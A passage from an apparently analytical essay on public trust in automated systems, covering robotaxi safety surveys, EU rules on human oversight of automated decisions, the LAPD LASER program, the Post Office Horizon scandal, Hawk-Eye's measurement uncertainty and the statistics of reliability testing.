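The evidence is mixed on whether Americans have become more accepting of driverless cars as the cars have driven more miles, as they should have if a good record were enough to earn acceptance. The share who think driverless vehicles are the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2026, according to a Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. But 55% told the market researchers Cox Automotive that they were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*.

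One possible explanation is that trust in the cars and willingness to use them are changing separately. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 the public's impression of the company declined while the share who would consider using its cars rose. The Pew and Cox surveys came before California's freeway bar, so they can't show its effect.

The gap between riders and everyone else is much larger than any change over time. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Much of this gap could be self-selection, since nervous people are less likely to book a ride. But according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), 83% of riders in Cox's survey said their view of the cars improved after a ride,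 which suggests that riding itself has some effect.

Riders may not be learning anything about safety from their trips. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) puts the average Waymo trip at about 3.9 miles. For trips of that length, a passenger could expect an injury-causing crash about once in 380,000 trips at Waymo's rate and about once in 68,000 at the human rate. Nobody takes enough taxis to notice the difference. Riders are probably responding to how smoothly and cautiously the car drives, and they might be just as pleased with a car five times as likely to crash. Their trust may be about right for city streets, but riding in the car gives them little reason for it.

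In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that expansion will require cars that are "magnitudes safer". A 95% reduction in serious crashes is a twentyfold improvement, so Waymo may already meet even Reimer's standard on city streets. The surveys do not show whether the doubters haven't heard this, don't believe it, or would rather have a human driver.

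### People who never agreed to share the road

Pedestrians, cyclists and road workers, unlike passengers, do not choose to be near a robotaxi. Hatlestad, a climate campaigner in San Diego, wants local people to have a say over the vehicles on their streets, but in California that power belongs to state agencies. The board of San Diego's transit system has voted to oppose Waymo's expansion unless there is local oversight. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who used to champion the company, now demands, "Prove it before you deploy it." Three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, according to a survey by the University of Texas at Austin.

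The usual reply is that bystanders never agreed to human drivers either, and human drivers injure them much more often. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 93. Delaying driverless cars also exposes people to risks they never agreed to, including being hit by a human driver in the meantime.

This reply is strong on the amount of harm, but it doesn't fully answer a complaint about who decides. The people who gain and the people who lose are not always the same. A worker inside a freeway closure may have had little to fear from ordinary drivers, who mostly obey the signs, and greater safety for pedestrians downtown would not console her much.

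Nobody could collect consent from everyone on a public road, so the nearest substitute is probably a public body that can set conditions and withdraw permission. California has one, and it used its power on November 11. Texas relies more on companies' own assurances. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*, its rules let companies certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. The objection is stronger in Texas, even though the cars are the same.

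### A record that the company keeps

Outsiders can judge a crash record only if they know how far the cars drove. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate how often those companies' cars crash. The IIHS study itself had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

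Waymo can reply that its crash counts come from reports it must file by law, that it publishes the data for anyone to reanalyse, and that a regulator can punish it for leaving crashes out. This seems good enough for crashes, but it works less well for other problems a robotaxi can cause. California requires Waymo to report where its cars stop away from the kerb and how long stoppages last, which a fire chief would want to know, but the company has redacted this information as confidential, as Hatlestad complains.

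Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. If she is right, the redactions are risky for the company as well as annoying to its critics. Waymo's competitors cannot yet argue from a good record, because they have not published one that anybody can check.

### Software that keeps changing

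Reimer also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the 271 million miles. Waymo pools data from all its releases because dividing the miles between them would leave too little data for each. It adds that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because the service has grown, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking.

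A better defence is that the record reflects how the company builds and checks its software, not just one version. People give similar credit to an airline that buys a new model of aircraft. But the company deserves that credit only to the extent that it can catch its own mistakes, and the freeway corrections that failed after May are evidence against its ability to do so.

The size of Waymo's fleet gives some protection against an update that makes the cars less safe. The cars give half a million rides a week, at 3.9 miles each, which adds up to about 2 million miles. Drivers with the human crash rate would have about seven injury-causing crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars now have one or two. If an update made the cars as dangerous as the average driver, the extra crashes would probably show up within weeks, although people would have been hurt by then. Serious crashes are rare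 enough that an increase could take months to detect.

Some faults might never appear in the crash rate. A car that misreads a police officer's hand signals usually won't crash as a result. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) proposes that federal standards require manufacturers to identify such situations and demonstrate what their cars will do in each. A test before each release is much better evidence about these faults than another hundred million miles of ordinary driving.

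## The case for answerable people and institutions

Suppose a welfare agency's software decides 50,000 claims a year and gets 98% of them right. It still gets 1,000 wrong each year, and a report showing 98% accuracy doesn't help those claimants. If the software wrongly refuses a woman's claim, she needs someone who can tell her why, look at her payslips and pay her. On this view, people accept a decision when someone can explain it, change it and answer for it, so technical evidence alone isn't enough.

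Technical evidence also leaves some choices open. The agency could adjust the software to refuse fewer honest claimants, but it would then pay more dishonest ones. Testers can measure that trade-off, but their results can't determine how many honest people the agency may refuse to catch fraud. Somebody has to decide that, and claimants may reasonably want to know who did.

People who hold this view disagree about who should answer for a decision. Some want a responsible person to make each decision, or at least to be able to overturn it. Others care more about whether the institution that runs the machine can be relied on to do its duty.

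### A person who can change the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has included a right of this kind since it took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would normally cover refusing someone a loan but not choosing which shoe advert to show them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as when a contract makes the decision necessary or the person has explicitly consented. Legislation can also authorise such decisions. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

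The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. If a clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal a bank's software proposes, the bank could say that a person decided. Europe's data protection authorities have said in guidance that this isn't enough, and that the clerk needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

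An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

Article 22 may still change. AK Europa complains that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped this proposal. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own. Until Parliament and the member states agree on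 a new law, the existing article applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess benefit claims, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also says that they should remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

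None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

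If the refusal was fully automated, Article 22 lets the woman whose claim was refused challenge it herself. Article 14 should mean that the official who hears her complaint can understand and overrule the system. Neither article guarantees that the official will notice a mistake.

The United States has no general right of this kind, but there are proposals for particular settings. One bill in Senator Markey's *AI accountability agenda*, the No Robot Bosses Act, would stop employers from relying primarily on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and firing. It would also let employees appeal to a human and require employers to evaluate a system's effects on workers before using it. So its supporters want human appeals in addition to checks made before the system is used.

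### What people want besides accuracy

Large majorities of Americans say they want a legal right to deal with a person. In a Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 adults, 79% wanted this right in medical and mental health care, 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and about 73% in government, as reported in The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). The researchers were surprised that daily users of AI, and people who view it positively, also wanted regulation.

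But people can tell a pollster they want a right without giving anything up for it. The poll doesn't show how many would wait three weeks for a human decision, or pay more for one, if a machine could decide today.

A larger survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, covered 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. But 34% would let it assist with hiring if it didn't make the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. Keeping a person in charge clearly makes AI acceptable to many people who would otherwise reject it, though between 45% and 54% said AI shouldn't be used in these decisions at all.

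Neither survey clearly supports this view, since people may want a human simply because they think humans make fewer mistakes. If so, they want accuracy, and good enough test results might change their minds.

Interview research suggests that people judge automated decisions on more than accuracy. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people to discuss hypothetical automated decisions about matters such as loans, insurance and promotion at work. Some objected to a system judging them by statistics about other people, however good the statistics were, and some found it undignified. The paper's title, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, comes from one complaint, which a more accurate percentage would not answer. However, the researchers also found that thinking about a decision as automated could make it seem less unjust. In their experiments no single style of explanation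 came out best, which suggests that a legal right to an explanation may not be enough.

Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops about algorithms in child welfare, where software can help officials decide which families to investigate. Participants included families who had dealt with the system and people who worked in it. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), the researchers report that distrust of the existing system contributed heavily to participants' discomfort with the algorithms. A parent who already fears the agency is unlikely to be reassured to hear that one of its caseworkers will have the final say.

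In these small studies, people mostly discussed hypothetical systems, so the findings can show which concerns exist but not how common they are. The child welfare study still gives good reason to look beyond the individual decision-maker.

### When institutions fail the duties entrusted to them

In 1993 the sociologist William Freudenburg used the word "recreancy" for the failure of people or institutions to carry out the duties that society has entrusted to them. He argued that the division of labour makes almost everyone depend on specialists whose work they can't check, such as the people who treat their water or inspect their aircraft. Even someone who knows nothing about the technology is therefore rational to worry about whether those specialists will do their jobs. In a survey about a proposed nuclear waste facility, Freudenburg found that trust in the responsible institutions explained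 people's attitudes much better than their demographic characteristics or general values did.

Later researchers developed this into what they call the recreancy theorem. Harper and Weber apply it to automated decision systems in their 2022 paper, *Fiduciary Responsibility*. They argue that the public is more likely to accept a risky technology if it is technically competent, it brings a public benefit, and the institution runs it with integrity, without misusing it or harming some groups more than others. They call this last condition fiduciary responsibility.

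They also cite a national survey on government monitoring of computer networks, in which technical effectiveness and social justice were equally associated with trust and support. This is a correlation, and people who already support a programme may be inclined to speak well of it. But if the finding is right, evidence of competence and evidence of integrity matter about equally.

Their main case is the Los Angeles Police Department, which in 2011 began using a program called LASER to identify people it considered likely to commit violent crimes. The program gave people points for things like gang membership, violent crimes and contacts with officers. Police then put the highest scorers on "chronic offender" bulletins, with photographs and descriptions, so that officers could find and approach them. Since contacts with officers could add points, being on a bulletin could in principle help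 keep someone on it.

The department told the public little about this. Harper and Weber found only sporadic news stories and press releases from 2012 to 2014, and protests did not grow until about 2016. A local group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, asked for records in 2017 and 2018 and sued when the department failed to provide them, after which records came out slowly.

In 2019, eight years after LASER began, the department's Inspector General audited it. Latinos and African Americans made up 84% of active "chronic offenders". Judging whether the list was biased would require comparing that figure with another, such as these groups' share of the people who commit violent crime in the city. The audit also found that 44% of the people labelled chronic offenders had no arrests for violent crime or only one, which is damaging by the program's own standard. The department ended LASER that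 year.

The Los Angeles Police Department also used PredPol, which predicted where burglaries and car thefts would happen. It treated crimes somewhat like earthquakes, with more likely to follow nearby. Critics said it mostly sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The department dropped it in 2020, citing budget pressures from COVID-19.

I think the most useful fact about LASER is that people were involved all the way through.

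Officers interpreted the scores, circulated the bulletins and decided whom to approach. A rule requiring a human decision-maker would have changed very little, because residents objected to what the department was doing and how little it would say about it.

Harper and Weber want police to be open about the stages that follow a prediction. The department would tell people what it decided, why, and what data it used. It would hold public meetings before acting, publish a document on how officers may respond to a prediction, and let trusted experts audit the results. They consider this openness necessary but not sufficient for fiduciary responsibility.

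The case doesn't show that residents would have accepted LASER if the department had announced everything in 2011. They might have objected just as strongly, and the program ended when the audit revealed how it worked. Someone who wants systems verified before use could also cite the case, since a simple check of the list against arrest records would have exposed the problem early. But the department had those records all along, and no one outside it had the power to make it check them.

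### Outside scrutiny as a legal duty

Audit laws are meant to supply that power, so that scrutiny doesn't depend on an institution's goodwill or on campaigners with lawyers. New York City has enforced one since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and publish a summary of the results.

The results have been poor. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can decide that its recruiters keep enough discretion to exempt its software, and so use the presence of a responsible person to avoid outside scrutiny, much as a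 clerk's click might take a bank outside Article 22.

Illinois has imposed a broader duty on the companies that make the most advanced AI models. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028 and should make it harder for a developer to be the only judge of its own conduct. But the law is aimed at developers, not at the police forces, employers and welfare agencies that use automated systems to make decisions about people, so a similar law in California would probably not have applied to LASER.

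Audit laws also require people to trust whoever writes and enforces them. A CBS News poll found that majorities of Americans across age groups and education levels doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI. Yet 59% of people in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation. Many Americans seem to want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it will do so well.

### Making a bad system look respectable

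Critics object that making a person responsible for a bad system can make it look acceptable without improving it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight gives agencies cover to adopt faulty or controversial software, because officials can always point to the human who has the final say. Such a policy reassures the public but doesn't protect it if that human can't do what the policy assumes.

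The human may also end up taking the blame. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, discusses what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a worker using an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. Khan asks whether a hospital worker would be responsible if an algorithm's bad advice endangered a patient, and whether workers have the training to interpret such advice or the right to reject it. A nurse who has ninety seconds per case, and whose manager queries every override, is formally responsible but has little practical chance to check or reject the advice.

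Institutions can misuse answerability too. Several measures that Harper and Weber suggest, such as press releases and town halls, could improve a police department's reputation without changing its software. Their theory makes this risk worse because it concerns whether the public *perceives* an institution as honest and competent. O'Neill's warning about pursuing trust instead of trustworthiness applies here. In several welfare scandals, officials who had the authority to stop a faulty system defended it instead.

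The best reply is to ask agencies for more than a name and an explanation. An agency could publish how often its reviewers change a decision, how long an appeal takes and what happens to the system when many appeals succeed. A reversal rate near zero would give an auditor a reason to recheck a sample of cases from scratch, though it would not prove that reviewers were approving decisions without checking them, since the software might be very good. Green proposes a stricter version. Before the public reviews the plan, an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its human overseers can do what it expects of them.

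This would answer much of the objection, but it also means giving up the idea that answerability can replace technical evidence. An official without reliable test results can't explain why a system deserves to be used, and may not know that anything needs correcting. In Los Angeles, the people in charge had nothing specific to answer for until an audit examined the list itself.

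## The case that people rely on unverified machines too readily

On the fourth view, refusing to trust machines is a lesser problem than trusting them too readily, because people and institutions already act on the output of machines whose error rates nobody has shown them. Hardly anyone asks to see test results for a satnav, for example. People who worry about winning public acceptance often assume instead that the public is reluctant. If the fourth view is right, wide use of a system is poor evidence that it deserves to be used, and a regulator who waited for the public to object to a bad system might wait for years.

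Supporters of this view argue that people stop asking how often a machine is wrong once it is in place and produces precise-looking answers, even if they distrust some other machines, such as driverless cars. Their best-known example is a set of accounts.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Sub-postmasters run most of Britain's post offices, often alongside a small shop. In the late 1990s the Post Office began moving their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should have.

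An invented case shows how a software fault could lead to an accusation. A branch opens with £10,000 in cash and a customer pays in £2,000, so it now holds £12,000. The software records the deposit twice, expects £14,000, and reports a shortfall of £2,000. The sub-postmaster counts the cash again and still finds £12,000. If she pays the £2,000 herself, the books balance and the sign of a fault disappears. If she signs accounts that say the cash is there, she can be charged with false accounting. If she does neither, it looks as if she stole the money.

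Something similar happened on a very large scale with the Post Office's faulty Horizon system. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that thousands of sub-postmasters lost their livelihoods after repaying unexplained losses. Courts convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, and only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted were not convicted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 went to prison.

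The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports 90 such convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about 8 a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. Either sub-postmasters had become far more dishonest, or the Post Office had become far better at catching them, or something was wrong with the accounts. The Post Office might have believed that its new system was catching thieves the old methods had missed, but it could have tested that, for example by checking whether the accused had any money they couldn't explain.

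More than 500 sub-postmasters brought a joint case against the Post Office in 2017. The Post Office agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Public anger peaked only in January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about the scandal. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing around 900 convictions at once.

In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the harm to victims and their compensation. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what they suffered. Another 10 attempted suicide, and around 10,000 people are eligible to claim compensation. Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should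 have known that the version of Horizon used until 2010 could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as that version was in use. Fujitsu employees also knew about the bugs. The rest of the report, which may assign blame, was still delayed in mid-2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

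These findings complicate the use of Horizon as an example of misplaced trust. The people who used the system every day often doubted it, since they knew they hadn't taken the money. Some of the people who defended it had reason to know better, which is closer to dishonesty than to credulity. The courts are the clearest example of excessive trust, because judges and juries had no stake in Horizon's reputation and still convicted almost everyone the Post Office prosecuted.

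### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it easier for courts to rely on unverified computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a computer-produced document to prove a fact had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. From 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the result as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

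The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but no longer had to begin by proving that the software worked. The sub-postmaster in the invented case would first have to produce some evidence that Horizon might have been faulty, and only then would the Post Office have to prove that it had worked. She would need transaction logs, error reports and probably an expert, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records and knew about faults in other branches. Recounting her cash would only confirm that it didn't match Horizon's total.

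The old rule might not have saved her, because the Post Office insisted its data was always accurate and could probably have found a witness to say so in court. But the witness would have had to answer questions about faults, which could have exposed some of them earlier.

A practical argument for the presumption is that computer evidence now appears in a huge number of prosecutions, including most driving cases, and the courts might slow drastically if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The Ministry therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and excluding evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. That boundary is hard to draw, because a breathalyser also calculates its result.

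A better objection to the legal presumption is that it applies equally to all software, from a pocket calculator to a national accounting network. In Lee and See's terms, it has almost no resolution, meaning that the level of trust barely varies with a system's capability.

The presumption is still in force after the scandal. The Ministry took evidence about it from January to April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing it in criminal and other proceedings. Her amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most routine evidence would have been admitted without argument. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal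 courts handle cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said that this left the "absurdity" in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

Arbuthnot also described a letter from the minister comparing other countries' rules on digital evidence. France requires proof that the evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating it. He pointed out that criminal justice in these countries still functioned. That is a fair reply to the practical argument, though a summary of a letter can't show how strictly their courts apply the rules.

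Changing the Criminal Procedure Rules may not be enough. The committee that writes them agreed that they could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*). The minutes record no discussion of computer evidence, but the presumption about computers is also common law. If the same limit applies, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more about their software but could not remove the presumption.

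The Post Office is contesting appeals by people convicted on the evidence of older systems, including Capture, which branches used before Horizon. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, has told MPs that legislation should overturn these convictions, but says the Post Office has to follow the court's rules until then. Arbuthnot finds this "unconvincing", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

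### Hawk-Eye's exact mark

Horizon's faults were hidden from almost everyone who relied on its figures. People can also overlook the errors of a ball-tracking system, even though its makers publish an average error on their website.

Hawk-Eye follows a tennis ball with several cameras. Software finds the ball in each frame, calculates its position in three dimensions, and fits a path through those positions. The ball may land between frames, so the software has to estimate where it bounced. Viewers then see an animation in which the ball leaves one sharp mark, either touching the line or missing it.

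The sociologists Collins and Evans argue in *You cannot be serious!* (2008) that this animation can mislead people about how certain the measurement is. Their main example is the 2007 Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. A shot by Nadal looked long to Federer, the umpire and television viewers, but Hawk-Eye showed it as in. Its makers later said that the ball was in by 1 mm and that the system's average error was 3.6 mm.

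Collins and Evans calculate that if errors of that average size followed the usual bell curve, their standard deviation, a measure of their spread, would be about 1.25 times the average error, or 4.5 mm. About 1 measurement in 20 would then be wrong by more than 9 mm, and 1 in 100 by more than 11.7 mm.

One can also estimate the chance that a ball shown as in was really out. Suppose the system isn't biased towards either call and balls are equally likely to land anywhere within a few centimetres of the line's outer edge. A ball shown 1 mm in was really out if the error was more than 1 mm in the wrong direction. One millimetre is about 0.22 standard deviations (1 ÷ 4.5), and errors at least that large in a given direction happen about 41% of the time.

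| Where the animation shows the ball | Chance that it was really out |
|---|---|
| 1 mm in | 41% |
| 3 mm in | 25% |
| 5 mm in | 13% |
| 10 mm in | 1% |

On these assumptions, the call that angered Federer was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but the animation looked as definite as it would have for a ball 10 cm inside the line.

The same system would still get nearly every other call right. An error of 3.6 mm can change the call only if the ball lands within 3.6 mm of the edge, on the side from which the error would carry it across. If balls land evenly across a band extending 100 mm either side of the edge, the system gets 3.6 ÷ 200, or about 1.8%, of those calls wrong. It would be true to say that the system gets about 98% of fairly close calls right, but a viewer could understandably mistake that figure for the chance that the 1 mm call was correct.

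The International Tennis Federation tested electronic line-calling systems, and its rules at the time allowed a wrong call on a ball within 5 mm of the line's outside edge, as long as the measurement was off by no more than 10 mm. A full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, and only about a tenth of them landed within 5 mm of the line. The system had therefore passed a real test, but one that included only about a dozen of the hardest calls.

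These figures date from 2007 and 2008, and Hawk-Eye may well have become more accurate since. A smaller error would narrow the doubtful band but not remove it. Federer may also have been wrong. Hawk-Eye's makers argued that a fast ball can touch the line and skid, so people see it leave the ground well beyond the line and think it was out.

Collins and Evans show how the animation could mislead people, but they did not survey viewers to find out how many it misled. The players in their examples weren't misled. In Dubai that year, Hawk-Eye called a shot by Mikhail Youzhny in, although the ball had left a visible mark outside the line. Nadal, the umpire and even Youzhny thought it was out. The call stood because officials had to accept the system's ruling.

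People can also have good reason to accept such a ruling without believing it. In cricket, a wicket counts as broken only if one of the small wooden bails on top falls off, and nobody calls the bails inaccurate when a ball brushes the stumps without dislodging them. Collins and Evans note that tennis could come to treat Hawk-Eye the same way, letting its ruling define "in". Its errors are unlikely to favour either player, and accepting its rulings lets the match continue.

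They propose showing the uncertainty with each call, for instance as a circle around the mark, and perhaps replaying a point when confidence falls below 99%. On the figures above, that would mean replaying any point in which the decisive ball landed within about a centimetre of the edge. Tennis authorities could reasonably decide that replays are too much trouble but still show the circle, which would take almost no effort and let viewers see that they were accepting a convention.

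### People who use AI without trusting it

Polls about AI show a similar gap between using a machine and trusting it. In a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans in early 2026, 51% said they had used AI for research, up from 37% in an earlier poll, but only 21% said they trusted its information most or almost all of the time. So at least 30% of Americans had used AI for research without trusting it that often.

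The pattern extends beyond the United States. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. This last figure is the most worrying, because doubting a machine does little good if people then use its answers unchecked.

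In a smaller Finnish study of a similar issue, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, which are supposed to find and weigh all the relevant studies on a question. AI agents draft the research questions, search terms, summaries and final report. The researcher must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the report.

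After using a system for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. The researchers conclude that compulsory checkpoints don't guarantee that anyone checks. A person can approve a report with a click without reading the sources, and the record will look the same as if she had read them.

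This evidence is suggestive but weak. The participants were mostly software engineering students and researchers, recruited through a university portal, LinkedIn and emails. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of people willing to skip checking could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 47%. Nobody completed a full review. The researchers collected the answers in late 2025 for a general usability study and analysed them for this purpose later. They recorded what participants said about trust, but not whether participants opened the sources.

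The study also didn't compare the ratings with the accuracy of the summaries. If the summaries were excellent, the 22 may have been better calibrated than the 19. People who trusted the output more also expected the system to save them more time, though none had used it enough to know. This hints that their trust came from something other than evidence, but the correlation was modest (0.30, where 1 is a perfect match) and may only mean that some people like AI more than others do.

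### Whether use shows acceptance

Supporters of this view sometimes assume too quickly that people who use a machine have accepted it. Sub-postmasters used Horizon every working day because the Post Office required them to, and many complained about the system.

Other people use a tool only where mistakes do little harm. Someone who asks AI for the name of a half-remembered film will know at once if the answer is wrong, and can ask again. It can be sensible for her to use it even if she trusts it very little. This could explain much of the gap in the Quinnipiac poll, and would also fit the Rutgers survey, in which few Americans said they would let unsupervised AI make important decisions about people. Many of the same people presumably use AI to plan a holiday, which is consistent with that view.

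People's use of unverified machines is only weak evidence that they rely on them too readily. Stronger evidence would show people following a machine when it was wrong, even though they had a real choice and an easy way to check. Experiments on automation bias test this directly.

The reply about minor mistakes has a gap, because a mistake that does little harm to the person relying on the machine may do serious harm to someone else. When Horizon reported a false shortfall, the sub-postmaster paid it, and the Post Office could even gain money from its own faulty software. A researcher who approves an unchecked review saves an afternoon, but a doctor who later relies on it may treat patients badly. The people with the best reason to doubt the output often have the least power to reject it. When others bear most of the harm, users can rationally skip the checks, so their willingness to use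 the machine is even weaker evidence that it is safe.

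## How much of an automated system can be verified

To avoid trusting a machine too readily, people need to know how often it fails. Testing can establish this well for common failures but not for very rare ones, including the failures that kill people in aircraft, reactors and cars.

### How long a test without failures has to be

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). Testers want to show that the rate is no higher than some limit *R*. A system exactly at the limit would get through the test by luck with probability e^(−Rt), and a worse system would be less likely to get through. For statistical confidence *C*, testers therefore choose *t* so that e^(−Rt) = 1 − *C*, which gives

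*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3.0, so testers need about 3,000 hours without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand hours. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. The formula also applies to miles driven or demands on a safety system.

The table applies it to four claims. The rates for human drivers are American averages from 2013, which Kalra and Paddock (2016) use in *Driving to safety*, a study of how far driverless cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety.

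| Claim | Test needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| A car causes no more than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the human rate | 3.9 million miles |
| A car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate | 275 million miles |
| A reactor's protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| An aircraft system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

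The last claim is a real requirement in civil aviation, and it is less strict than it looks. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems. Yet testers running 1,000 copies of the software side by side would need about 340 years to test the claim.

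Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that an observer with no prior opinion of a system, after seeing it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must therefore have expected close to a million before the test began.

Some complex systems have been extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from years of use, and a regulator who has to decide on a system before it is used doesn't have that evidence.

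### What 270 million miles can show

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in that calculation.

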